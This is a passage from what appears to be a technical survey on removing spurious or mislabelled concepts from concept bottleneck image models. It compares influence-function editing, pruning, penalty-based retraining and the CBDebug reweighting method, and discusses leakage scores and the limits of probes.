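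False species labels lowered performance the most. For these, editing raised accuracy from about 0.773 to 0.796 and the F1 score from about 0.769 to 0.782. Scores also recovered after editing for the other two kinds of noise. For individual concept labels, the edited model's F1 score was within 0.003 of the retrained model's.

The paper states that editing kept over 99% of the recovery. This seems too high, because a gap of 0.003 would be almost a quarter of the 0.013 F1 gain after removing the false species labels. The figure makes more sense as a share of the retrained model's total score. The researchers also knew exactly what to remove because they had added the noise themselves.

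Another experiment removed the noise in ten rounds of 1% each. Each edit started from the previous edited model, so errors could have built up. For false species labels, the edited model's final accuracy was within 0.002 of the retrained model's. For concept deletion, the edited model's accuracy stayed below the retrained model's by a roughly constant amount.

Lin and colleagues attribute this steady gap to the difficulty of removing concepts, but they don't identify a mechanism. If every edit had added a similar error, the gap would have grown. The result is encouraging for anyone deleting concepts one at a time, although the ten rounds of 1% covered only about 11 of CUB's 112 concepts.

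Hu and colleagues checked more directly whether editing erased the influence of removed examples. They used a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. The average score was 0.0635 for 200 training photographs and 0.0495 for 200 photographs the model had never seen. Editing out the training photographs lowered their average score to 0.0521, closing about four-fifths of the gap. Hu and colleagues report no comparable test for concepts, such as whether the edited network still contains information about a deleted one.

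### Are influence estimates reliable in deep networks?

The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not meet this condition. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that this can make the estimates poor. Their first experiments used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. They removed training examples, retrained, and compared the actual effects on a test example with the estimates.

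The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it substantially. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to greater curvature in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate. The accuracy of the estimates also depended on the test example. On ImageNet, a very large photograph dataset, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

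Several later papers question what these failures mean. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the procedures for checking the estimates are at fault. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) accepts that some reported failures depend on the test procedure but still describes the classical method as often unreliable in deep networks. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cites work that attributes much of the error to random differences between training runs. Those differences would affect any comparison with a single retrained model.

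Bae and colleagues give the most detailed reply. They divide the difference between an influence estimate and retraining into five parts:

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The estimate starts from the trained model, while retraining starts from random parameters and may reach a different solution |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the estimate close to the original parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | The original training stopped early, so retraining also changes the model by fitting the other examples better |
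| Linearisation error | The estimate treats a curved path as a straight line |
| Solver error | The calculation with the inverse Hessian is approximate |

The first three parts caused most of the difference across tasks that included image classification and language modelling. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which is how the model would change if we removed an example while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions close to what they were.

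This doesn't explain all the earlier results. Basu and colleagues trained their Iris networks to convergence and then retrained them starting from those parameters, so neither the warm-start gap nor the non-convergence gap should have contributed much to the drop in correlation.

The answer that Bae and colleagues describe is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it is less suitable for deleting a spurious concept, where the aim is to change the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues use damping and compare their edits with retraining from scratch, so at least the first two gaps apply to their edits. The edited g may stay closer to the original than a retrained g would, and could keep more of what the original learned from the deleted concept.

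Deleting a concept is also a larger change than removing one example, because it removes a label from every example. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends Bae and colleagues' question to whole groups of examples. The estimate matches the true response only to first order in the change in the group's weight, and a full deletion reduces that weight to zero. An edit is therefore reasonable for shortlisting deletions, but anyone who plans to use the repaired model should retrain it at least once and check the result.

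## Deleting spurious concepts: what experiments found

In their main tests, Hu and colleagues deleted concepts at random. Other researchers have deleted concepts that a person judged spurious, then tested the model on images where those concepts no longer predicted the final label.

The models in these experiments either discovered their own concepts in the training images or took them from text or small sets of example images. None was a CBM trained on human concept labels for every image, so there is no column of labels to delete. Removing a concept instead means setting its weights in the label predictor f to zero, sometimes followed by retraining. The results therefore apply to human-labelled CBMs only by analogy. For example, a model that discovers its own concepts has no concept loss to train it to recognise useful ones, so it may never learn to recognise webbed feet.

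### Setting weights to zero

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) turn a trained image network into a CBM. Each concept is a direction c in the network's embedding space. To find the direction for "dog", they fit a linear classifier to 50 pairs of images, one with a dog and one without, or use CLIP's embedding of the word. The concept's score for an image with embedding z is ⟨z, c⟩ / ‖c‖², and a sparse linear function f predicts the class from these scores.

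The researchers tested edits to f in ten scenarios built from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what appears alongside the main object. In one scenario, every training photograph of a bed also showed a dog, while the test photographs showed beds with cats. The researchers knew which concept was spurious and pruned it, their term for setting its weight to zero for the affected class only.

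Pruning a positive weight lowers the score for "bed" relative to the other classes. In a second version, they therefore scaled up the remaining positive weights for that class until their sum was the same as before. Suppose "bed" has weights of 3 for dog, 2 for headboard and 1 for pillow. Pruning leaves 2 and 1, and rescaling doubles them to 4 and 2. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

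| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned on images like the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid version | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

The hybrid version adds a second predictor that uses the embedding directly, to recover accuracy that the bottleneck loses. Editing helped it less, probably because the second predictor could still use information about the dog.

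Pruning without rescaling raised accuracy in five scenarios, lowered it in three and made no difference in two. Most of the average gain came from one scenario, cars photographed with cats, where accuracy rose from 62% to 76%. The figures appear to cover only the affected class, so part of the gain from rescaling may come from the model predicting that class more often, which could lower accuracy on other classes.

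Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, to choose which concepts to prune. In each of nine scenarios, a volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, and choosing them by their effect on test accuracy raised it to 74.0%. The volunteers therefore chose well without seeing any results. The gain ranged from 27 points for keyboards photographed with cats to 3 points for paintings photographed with lamps.

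In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) made similar edits to a model that learns its own concepts. PIP-Net learns "prototypes", image patches that recur across the training set. To score each class, it adds up the weights of the prototypes it finds in a new image. If it finds no relevant prototypes, every class scores zero and the model makes no prediction.

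In their skin-cancer dataset, half of the benign images contained coloured calibration patches and none of the malignant ones did. When the researchers used test images with such patches pasted next to malignant lesions, PIP-Net classified only 9.1% of them correctly. They found 43 prototypes that overlapped with the patches and set their weights to zero:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
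|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Full test set | 94.1% | 93.5% |

The edit worked without retraining because PIP-Net had also learned useful prototypes of the skin itself. The remaining prototypes were enough to classify benign images with a patch, even though the average number used per prediction fell from 13.6 to 2.6.

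In a hip-fracture model, 20 of the 42 prototypes for fractures responded only to an X-ray view that the hospital takes of immobile patients in the emergency room. After Nauta and colleagues disabled those 20, the model gave no answer for about half of the images with that view. Giving no answer is arguably safer than diagnosing a fracture from the type of X-ray, but the model could no longer help with those patients.

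### Penalising the model for using a concept

Another approach is to retrain the model with a penalty for using the unwanted concept. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, developed a method of this kind called ProtoPDebug. A user looks at the image regions that activate each prototype and marks the bad ones. Retraining then adds a "forgetting loss":

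(1/v) Σ_y max act(p, q)

Here v is the number of classes, and act measures how similar a prototype p is to a forbidden patch q. For each class y, the loss takes the maximum over all the class's prototypes and forbidden patches, so it penalises the prototype most similar to a patch the user rejected. The user can also mark good prototypes, and a second loss encourages the model to keep them.

The researchers tried this on five CUB species with misleading natural backgrounds. In the first round, the user rejected prototypes that showed branches and sky. Retraining mostly kept the model from learning these again, but the model learned new shortcuts. For one species, a chain replaced the branches. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of correction, and the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

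On chest X-rays, four rounds of debugging raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. This is a large improvement, but the final model was still poor, because a model that called every test image positive would have an F1 score of 0.51 for the positive class.

Repeated retraining takes time. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead produce many accurate prototype models at once, so a user can make corrections in real time.

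Yan and colleagues, who found networks using dark corners and rulers to diagnose melanoma, penalised an unwanted concept's influence on the prediction. They built a dataset, ConfDerm, from 3,576 images of skin lesions and divided it into five parts. In each part, every training image of one class had the same artefact, such as dark corners on every melanoma, but the test images did not follow this pattern. They converted the network's embeddings into scores for 12 clinical concepts and five artefacts, then trained a new final layer with a penalty on the square of ∂ŷ/∂h_j, the rate at which the prediction changes with the unwanted concept's score h_j.

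For images with dark corners, the share of melanomas the model recognised rose from 23.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy across both classes rose from 60.9% to 83.2%. The gain was smallest for images with air pockets, where the share of melanomas recognised rose from 55.8% to 60.0%.

The type of final layer mattered a great deal. The table shows overall accuracy, in per cent, on the part with dark corners:

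| Final layer | Pruned and rescaled | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 57.2 | 47.1 |
| Logic layer | 54.9 | 83.2 |
| Two-layer network | not tested | 83.1 |

The linear results are the most relevant to CBMs, because f is usually linear. In a linear layer, the rate of change is the concept's weight, so a strong penalty does much the same as deleting the concept and refitting f. With that penalty, the linear layer's accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Pruning and rescaling, which had worked on MetaShift, also failed here. The researchers explain that rescaling harmed the benign class, but they do not say why the penalty failed with a linear layer. Other concept scores may also have encoded dark corners, since they all come from the same embedding, but that would not explain why the nonlinear layers did so well.

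### Removal and retraining compared

The earlier studies used different models and data, so they can't show whether removal or retraining works better. Enouen and Galhotra compared the two on the same models. They trained PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds with three random seeds each. Six computer science graduate students then marked concepts as spurious, two for each trained copy of a model. For PIP-Net they looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each concept, and for Post-hoc CBM they read the concepts' names.

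The list for Post-hoc CBM combined CUB's bird attributes with general textures, scenes and objects, so it included many possible backgrounds. The researchers told the students that they had added some potentially spurious concepts, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

They tested each model as first trained, after removing the marked concepts, and after removal followed by ordinary retraining on the same data. For PIP-Net they retrained the whole network, so its concepts could change. For Post-hoc CBM they refitted only f. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations for the worst group:

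| Waterbirds model | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 63.5 | 25.8 ± 3.0 |
| Concepts removed | 92.6 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 61.2 | 13.9 ± 15.8 |
| Removed, then retrained | 92.4 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 66.9 | 33.2 ± 6.4 |

Removing spurious concepts helped PIP-Net slightly, but retraining undid most of the gain. For Post-hoc CBM, removal nearly halved worst-group accuracy, and retraining raised it above its original level. The PIP-Net changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weaker evidence than the Post-hoc CBM changes.

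The same pattern appeared on another version of MetaShift, where the task was to tell cats from dogs and the misleading cue was an indoor or outdoor setting. Removing the spurious concepts raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy from 52.4% to 55.0%, and retraining then lowered it to 53.3%. Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.9% after removal and rose to 84.4% after retraining.

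Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, choose which concepts to remove from Post-hoc CBM. Its instructions defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object but may correlate with the label because of dataset bias. It removed more concepts than the students did on average. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 2.5% after removal alone and rose to 38.0% after retraining.

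### Why removal alone can fail

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference between the two models. PIP-Net learned roughly 100 to 200 concepts, so it still had many bird features after the students removed the backgrounds. Post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30. They think that having so few concepts led it to ignore useful ones in favour of the background, so it had little to predict from once the background was gone. The sparse f in the worked example with webbed feet and water failed in the same way.

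The hip-fracture model fits this explanation, since it made no prediction for many images after losing almost half of its fracture prototypes. But PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM also differ in their image networks and in how they represent concepts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, an earlier workshop paper on the same approach, mentions that removal is not enough when the concepts are incomplete or entangled with one another.

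Removal may also have biased the model toward one class, as can happen when someone zeroes a weight without refitting the intercept. The results on CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair, suggest this. After GPT-3.5-turbo's removals, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. Losing useful information should make a two-class model guess, which would not normally take accuracy so far below 50%. A model that called almost everyone blond could score this low, because most of the celebrities have dark hair. Ordinary retraining raised average accuracy to 79.9%.

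If this is right, refitting f, or even just its intercept, can easily repair some of the damage from removing concepts. This would also help explain why rescaling worked better than pruning alone in the earlier MetaShift experiments.

### How retraining brought the background back

After refitting, f can also rely on substitutes for the removed concepts. In an example from Enouen and Galhotra, the original Post-hoc CBM's most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree", and those for waterbirds included "harbor" and "lake". After removal and ordinary retraining, the top five concepts for landbirds included "bamboo", and those for waterbirds included "water".

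This happened with reeds in the worked example. The students reviewed only the concepts the trained model used. If "bamboo" had no weight at that point, they had no chance to reject it. One remedy is to review the whole list before refitting f, including concepts with zero weight. Another is to repeat the review after each retraining, as ProtoPDebug does.

Retraining had similar effects on other datasets. For cats, "bookcase" was replaced by "bedroom", which also indicates an indoor photograph. On CelebA, "male face" disappeared from the top concepts for dark hair, but "counter", "ceiling" and "pillar" appeared. These have no obvious link to gender, so it is hard to tell whether they were proxies for it or noise.

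### How CBDebug works

Ordinary retraining uses the same biased images, so f still gains by predicting the background. Enouen and Galhotra designed a four-step method, CBDebug, to weaken the link between the background and the final label before retraining.

The method first turns the deleted concepts into labels by using the original model to score every training image for each one. If the user deleted "lake" and "forest", each image i gets a vector v_i of two scores, one per concept. The scores roughly indicate which birds are on water, although nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

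**2. Calculate a weight for each image.** The method pairs each v_i with the image's final label y_i. It then makes a second dataset by shuffling the final labels at random, which breaks any link between labels and backgrounds. A classifier η learns to estimate the probability that a pair came from the shuffled dataset. The weight of image i is

u_i = η(y_i, v_i) / (1 − η(y_i, v_i))

A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but more common after shuffling, so it gets a large weight. This technique is called permutation weighting. To make the weights more stable, the researchers average over five random shuffles, and the classifier never scores an image it was trained on.

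**3. Alter some of the images.** A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so the method also changes images that follow the misleading pattern. It alters image i with probability

((u_max − u_i) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights. Images with small weights are therefore the most likely to change. The exponent γ, usually 2, makes it less likely that the method alters useful images. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show rejected concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends 75% of the original with 25% of a synthetic image of a rejected concept. A waterbird on a lake might get a faint picture of bamboo, for instance, and its label stays the same. The choice of concept is random, so the same bird could also get more water.

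**4. Retraining.** Training uses the altered images and the weights from the second step. As before, all of PIP-Net is retrained, but only f is refitted in Post-hoc CBM.

We can check how well the second step works on Waterbirds, because its true backgrounds are known. If η were perfect and v_i recorded the background exactly, the weight would equal P(y) / P(y | background). Waterbirds make up 23.2% of all training images but only 1.6% of those on land, so a waterbird on land should have a weight of 0.232 / 0.0158 = 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user:

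| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Average weight in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weights reduce the link between bird type and background but don't remove it. Before weighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. With the weights from the experiment, the shares are about 61% and 12%. With ideal weights, both would be 26%. A likely reason is that the scores for the rejected concepts capture the background imperfectly. If a user overlooks a background concept, the scores will miss that part of the background.

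### Results of CBDebug

The researchers also tested weighting and image alteration separately, and tried ProtoPDebug on PIP-Net. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, with the students' choices of concepts:

| Method | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 25.8 ± 3.0 |
| Ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 6.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | not applicable |
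| Weighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 55.6 ± 15.2 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 11.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 |

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points for PIP-Net and 26.1 points for Post-hoc CBM. It also raised average accuracy, from 92.3% to 93.7% for PIP-Net and from 63.5% to 73.6% for Post-hoc CBM. On MetaShift, it raised worst-group accuracy by about 5 points for both models.

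For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, weighting produced all of the improvement, and altering the images as well seems to have added nothing. With GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, weighting alone again did slightly better than the full method (61.9% compared with 58.3%). PIP-Net, however, benefited from both. Someone repairing a model like Post-hoc CBM could therefore start with weighting alone, which is simpler and needs no synthetic images.

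The large standard deviations make these comparisons uncertain. For Post-hoc CBM, they were about 15 points for both weighting and CBDebug, four times the difference between the two. They come from only six debugging sessions, which shared three original models. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the variation to randomness in training, but the students' choices may also have contributed. Two students reviewing the same PIP-Net model on Waterbirds agreed on 97.9% of concepts, compared with only 51.4% for Post-hoc CBM. Judging a concept by its name seems to have been less reliable than looking at examples.

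ProtoPDebug may have done badly because each student gave feedback only once. It was designed for several rounds, with the user rejecting new shortcuts as they appear. Learning from Failure, a method that needs no user and estimates which training images go against a spurious pattern, reached 75.4% with PIP-Net. That is slightly better than removing the concepts the students had marked, so human feedback was clearly more useful only when combined with CBDebug.

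With GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, CBDebug improved Post-hoc CBM on all four datasets tested. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, although average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions whose test images did not share the training set's misleading artefacts, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, still close to chance (0.5). Altering images without weighting lowered the AUC to 0.19. The researchers had reduced the number of alterations for this dataset because synthetic pictures may not suit medical images.

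CBDebug does not guarantee sensible concepts. After retraining on Waterbirds, the top five concepts for each class all described birds. After retraining on CelebA, however, the top five for dark hair were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". "Dark color" is an improvement, but an expert would presumably reject at least three of the other four.

CBDebug weakens a rejected concept's link with every class because experts reject concepts for the whole task. This suits Waterbirds, but not a dataset in which snow is a reasonable clue for one species and a misleading one for another. Pruning in Post-hoc CBM and the forgetting loss in ProtoPDebug can both target a single class, so they suit such a dataset better.

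## Checking what a deletion changed

A deletion can raise worst-group accuracy and still leave a model that relies on irrelevant concepts. On CelebA, for example, the model repaired with CBDebug still used "granite" and "house" to identify dark hair. The checks below first compare the predictions of the original and edited models, then test whether the deleted concept still affects predictions through the remaining concepts.

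Several of these checks need test data that still have labels for the deleted concept. Anyone who deletes "water background" from the training data should therefore keep its labels for the test photographs. If those labels were wrong, someone has to relabel a sample of the test photographs.

### Retraining with several seeds

Training starts from random parameters and goes through the images in random order. A seed is a number that fixes both. For each seed, we train the original model and the model without the concept on the same images, then compare the two.

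Suppose the original model's accuracies over five seeds are 78, 81, 79, 83 and 80%, and the edited model's are 76, 79, 78, 80 and 78%. The two ranges overlap, but the edited model is worse on every seed, by 2 points on average with a standard error of 0.3. *Measuring What Matters* used ten seeds for most experiments and counted a difference as significant if a paired t-test on these within-seed differences gave p < 0.05.

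### Accuracy by class and by group

A useless model can have high overall accuracy. In one of that paper's experiments, 87.5% of the examples belonged to the same class, and one type of model scored 87.5% by always predicting that class. Reporting accuracy for each class would show this.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires splitting each class by the deleted concept, for example into waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Accuracy estimates are rough for small groups. If a group has 20 photographs and the model classifies 14 correctly, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so a single photograph changes a species' accuracy by more than 3 points.

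Retraining the concept predictor g can also change how well it predicts the remaining concepts, so we should compare its accuracy on them too. Researchers define this accuracy differently. Koh and colleagues average over concepts, but some later work counts a photograph as correct only if every concept is right. A model that is 97% accurate on each of 112 concepts would get every concept right in only 3% of photographs if its errors were independent.

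### Counting flipped predictions

Accuracy can stay the same while many predictions change. In this invented example, two models classify 100 birds as waterbirds or landbirds:

| Background | Birds | Right before and after | Repaired | Broken | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bird | 80 | 66 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Does not match | 20 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

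The model classified 80 birds correctly before and after the deletion, but 20 predictions flipped. Accuracy rose from 20% to 70% on images where the background doesn't match the bird, and fell from 95% to 82.5% on images where it does. This is the pattern we hope to see after deleting a spurious concept.

Deleting a concept can make the model misclassify birds it previously got right. If the concept was spurious, the original model may have been right about those birds for the wrong reason. If the concept was relevant but mislabelled, the new errors are a real loss, and correcting its labels instead might have avoided them.

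Some flips happen by chance, so we also need to count how often two copies of the original model trained with different seeds disagree. If they disagree on 18 birds out of 100, then 20 flips after the deletion are little evidence that the deletion had an effect. With more than two classes, a prediction can also change from one wrong class to another, which is neither a repair nor a break.

### Comparing the weights

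If a remaining concept's weight in the label predictor f grew sharply after the deletion, that concept may be a proxy for the deleted one, especially if its weight used to be zero. Retraining g can change the scale of its outputs, so we should multiply each weight by the standard deviation of that concept's predictions before comparing. Weight can also shift between correlated concepts from one seed to the next with little effect on predictions, so a change is more convincing if it appears with most seeds.

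A model trained on the recorded concept values can serve as a reference. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, call it a "concept oracle". They estimated how much each concept contributed to the oracle's predictions on CUB, then did the same for ordinary CBMs. Agreement with the oracle (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for a sequential CBM and 0.24 for a joint one. Models with the same concept list can therefore use the concepts quite differently.

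### Repeating the intervention tests

The last comparison is to correct the same concepts at test time in both models. Users can no longer correct a concept once it is deleted. This matters most when people can see the concept easily but g predicts it badly. Such a concept adds little to accuracy until someone corrects it, so a test without interventions would make the deletion look harmless.

Corrections to the remaining concepts may also become less useful after a deletion. If these corrections now lower accuracy, they may have erased leaked information that f was using.

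### How researchers discovered leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs to grade the OAI knee X-rays using one concept at a time, which amounts to deleting the other nine. The table shows the typical error in grades, with the range across the ten concepts:

| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
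| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was almost as accurate with one concept as with all ten, and far more accurate than a model given that concept's true value. Its single output must therefore have carried other information about the knee. A concept deleted from a joint CBM may have been useful even if accuracy barely changes, because leakage can make up for its loss.

Margeloiu and colleagues found much less of this in the sequential and independent models. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed, in the experiment with odd and even digits, that sequential models leak too. They also tested directly whether the outputs for the other concepts contain information about an omitted one. In their toy task with three independent concepts, they left one out of a joint CBM and tried to predict it from each remaining output. The AUC was about 0.75, whereas the true values of the remaining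 concepts would have given 0.5.

However, the outputs also predicted one another with AUCs above 0.6 when the model had all three concepts, so we should compare the AUC after a deletion with the AUC before it, not only with chance. Adding a spare, unlabelled output to absorb the missing concept did not reliably work.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez showed how leakage interferes with interventions. Suppose a model has only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. It can learn to give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs. The label predictor can then use this difference to tell cats from dogs, but a user who corrects "fur" to 1 erases it. On CUB, one of their joint models got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of birds, yet identified the species of 82.1%. Its accuracy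 fell when they corrected its concepts.

They also trained models on only some of the concepts. Joint models with soft concepts kept more of their accuracy than models that passed only zeros and ones to f. To measure how much a concept list leaves out, they define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information that the concepts c give about the label y, as a share of what the concepts and the image x give together. If C falls from 1 to 0.75 after a deletion, the concepts no longer contain a quarter of that information, and leakage could supply it. A lower score is not necessarily bad, because water counts as information about the bird if it predicts the bird in the dataset.

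*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) links leakage to incomplete concept lists. But Havasi and colleagues also found leakage on CUB, whose list they consider complete, so leakage can occur even with a complete list.

### A leakage score

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by asking whether predicted concepts are more useful than true ones. They rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the final label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first concept, two on the first two, and so on. One classifier in each pair receives the true values and the other receives the predictions of g. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's:

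LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gap_l, 0)

The sum runs over l, the number of concepts used, from 1 to k. Z is 1 minus the average F1 score from the true values, which keeps LEAK between 0 and 1. Here is an invented example with three concepts:

| Concepts used | F1 from true values | F1 from predictions | Gap counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest one | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Weakest two | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
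| All three | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

The average F1 from the true values is 0.667, so Z is 0.333 and LEAK is 0.35 / (3 × 0.333) = 0.35. This means the predictions closed 35% of the gap between the true concepts' scores and perfect scores.

We can check a deletion by calculating LEAK for the original and edited models using only the concepts they share. Z depends only on the true values, so it is the same for both models, and any difference in LEAK comes from the predictions.

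On Shapes3d, whose labels are exact, LEAK was 0.18 for the CBM trained on reference labels, 0.64 for Label-free CBM and 0.81 for LaBo. On CelebA, it ranged from 0.41 for the reference CBM to 0.99 for the CBM trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers. LLaVA-Phi3's prompt included the image's class before the question about each concept, which may explain the 0.99.

The LEAK score can be low even when a model's concepts leak information. On CUB, Label-free CBM scored 0.01, although it identified species well using concepts that matched their names badly. CUB's voted concept labels already identify the species almost perfectly, so the predicted concepts can hardly do better, whatever extra information they carry.

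False concept labels can also make a model appear to leak. In the earlier example with noisy labels, the recorded value of webbed feet matched the final label in 68% of photographs, while the true value matched it in 80%. If g learned to recognise webbed feet despite the noise, its predictions would be more useful than the recorded values, and LEAK would rise. Anyone repairing a mislabelled dataset should therefore calculate the score on a carefully relabelled sample.

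### Why probes can mislead

LEAK measures extra information about the final label. To look for the deleted concept itself, we can use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the edited model's outputs. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe's accuracy can be high even when the concept is gone, or low even when it remains.

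A probe can succeed even when the deleted concept is gone. On the Waterbirds training photographs, for example, a probe that uses only the type of bird can predict whether the background is water with 95% accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe trained to detect a water background may also use the bird, even when the water feature alone is enough. Suppose the model's outputs include a bird score of +1 or −1 and a water score. The water score is +1 or −1 when bird and background match, and +3 or −3 when they don't. Its sign always identifies the background correctly, but many classifiers tend towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. Using water alone gives a margin of 1, while giving equal weight to water and bird gives 1.41, so the probe uses both.

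A probe can also make a failed deletion look successful. Kumar and colleagues prove that two representations can give the same probe accuracy even though only one still depends on the concept. They also tested a method that trains a language model to keep a probe from detecting an unwanted concept. The task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". The probe's accuracy fell to about the level that the correlation between these words and contradiction would produce on its own, but the model still relied on the words.

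One improvement is to train the probe on examples with the same final label, such as waterbirds only, so that recognising the class no longer helps. Kumar and colleagues also propose a score that uses the model's predictions directly:

spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|

A is the model's accuracy on examples that go against the correlation. A* is the accuracy of a "clean" model on the same examples, after training on data in which the concept always has the same value. In the table of 100 birds, A rose from 20% to 70%. If a clean model reached 80%, the deletion would reduce the score from 0.75 to 0.125.

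The clean model may be poor if it has little training data. For example, only 1,241 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images have a water background. Because of the absolute value, a model that does better than the clean one also gets a positive score, so we should look at A and A* as well.

The most direct test is to change the concept in the input and see whether the prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues did this with synthetic text, and the results had a correlation of 0.83 with their score. For birds, we could paste the same bird onto land and onto water. If the model's predictions for the two images often differ after someone has deleted "water background", the background still affects them.

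### Benchmarks with known concepts

In real datasets, nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the label. *Measuring What Matters* provides two benchmarks that generate data from a known rule. One uses the Sudoku boards mentioned earlier, and the other uses drawings of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents.

There are 7,680 robots, which differ in nine body parts. Pointy feet add 8 to a robot's score, and five other features, such as a round head, add 6 each. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. The program subtracts a constant from the score so that Glorps and the other type of robot are equally common, then uses the result to set the probability that the robot is a Glorp. Someone who knew every feature could classify 99% of the robots correctly.

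The generator can hide concept labels at random, or more often when the concept is present. It can also produce written descriptions that leave out a body part. The reported experiments test incomplete concept lists, labels from CLIP, and corrections from a simulated expert who is 80% accurate. They do not vary the rate of missing or randomly flipped concept labels.

In the experiment on incomplete lists, the training robots had six of the ten foot shapes, and the list contained those six shapes instead of the general concept "pointy feet". The other four shapes appeared on 40% of the test robots. Even after the researchers corrected every listed concept, the CBM classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the other test robots. With "pointy feet" on the list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

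Three other types of model, which pass extra image information to the label predictor, did not solve the problem. One was the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept as a vector. A probe trained on robots with the new foot shapes predicted from these vectors whether the feet were pointy with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the original shapes was 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The vectors contained the information, but the CEM's label predictor made little use of it.

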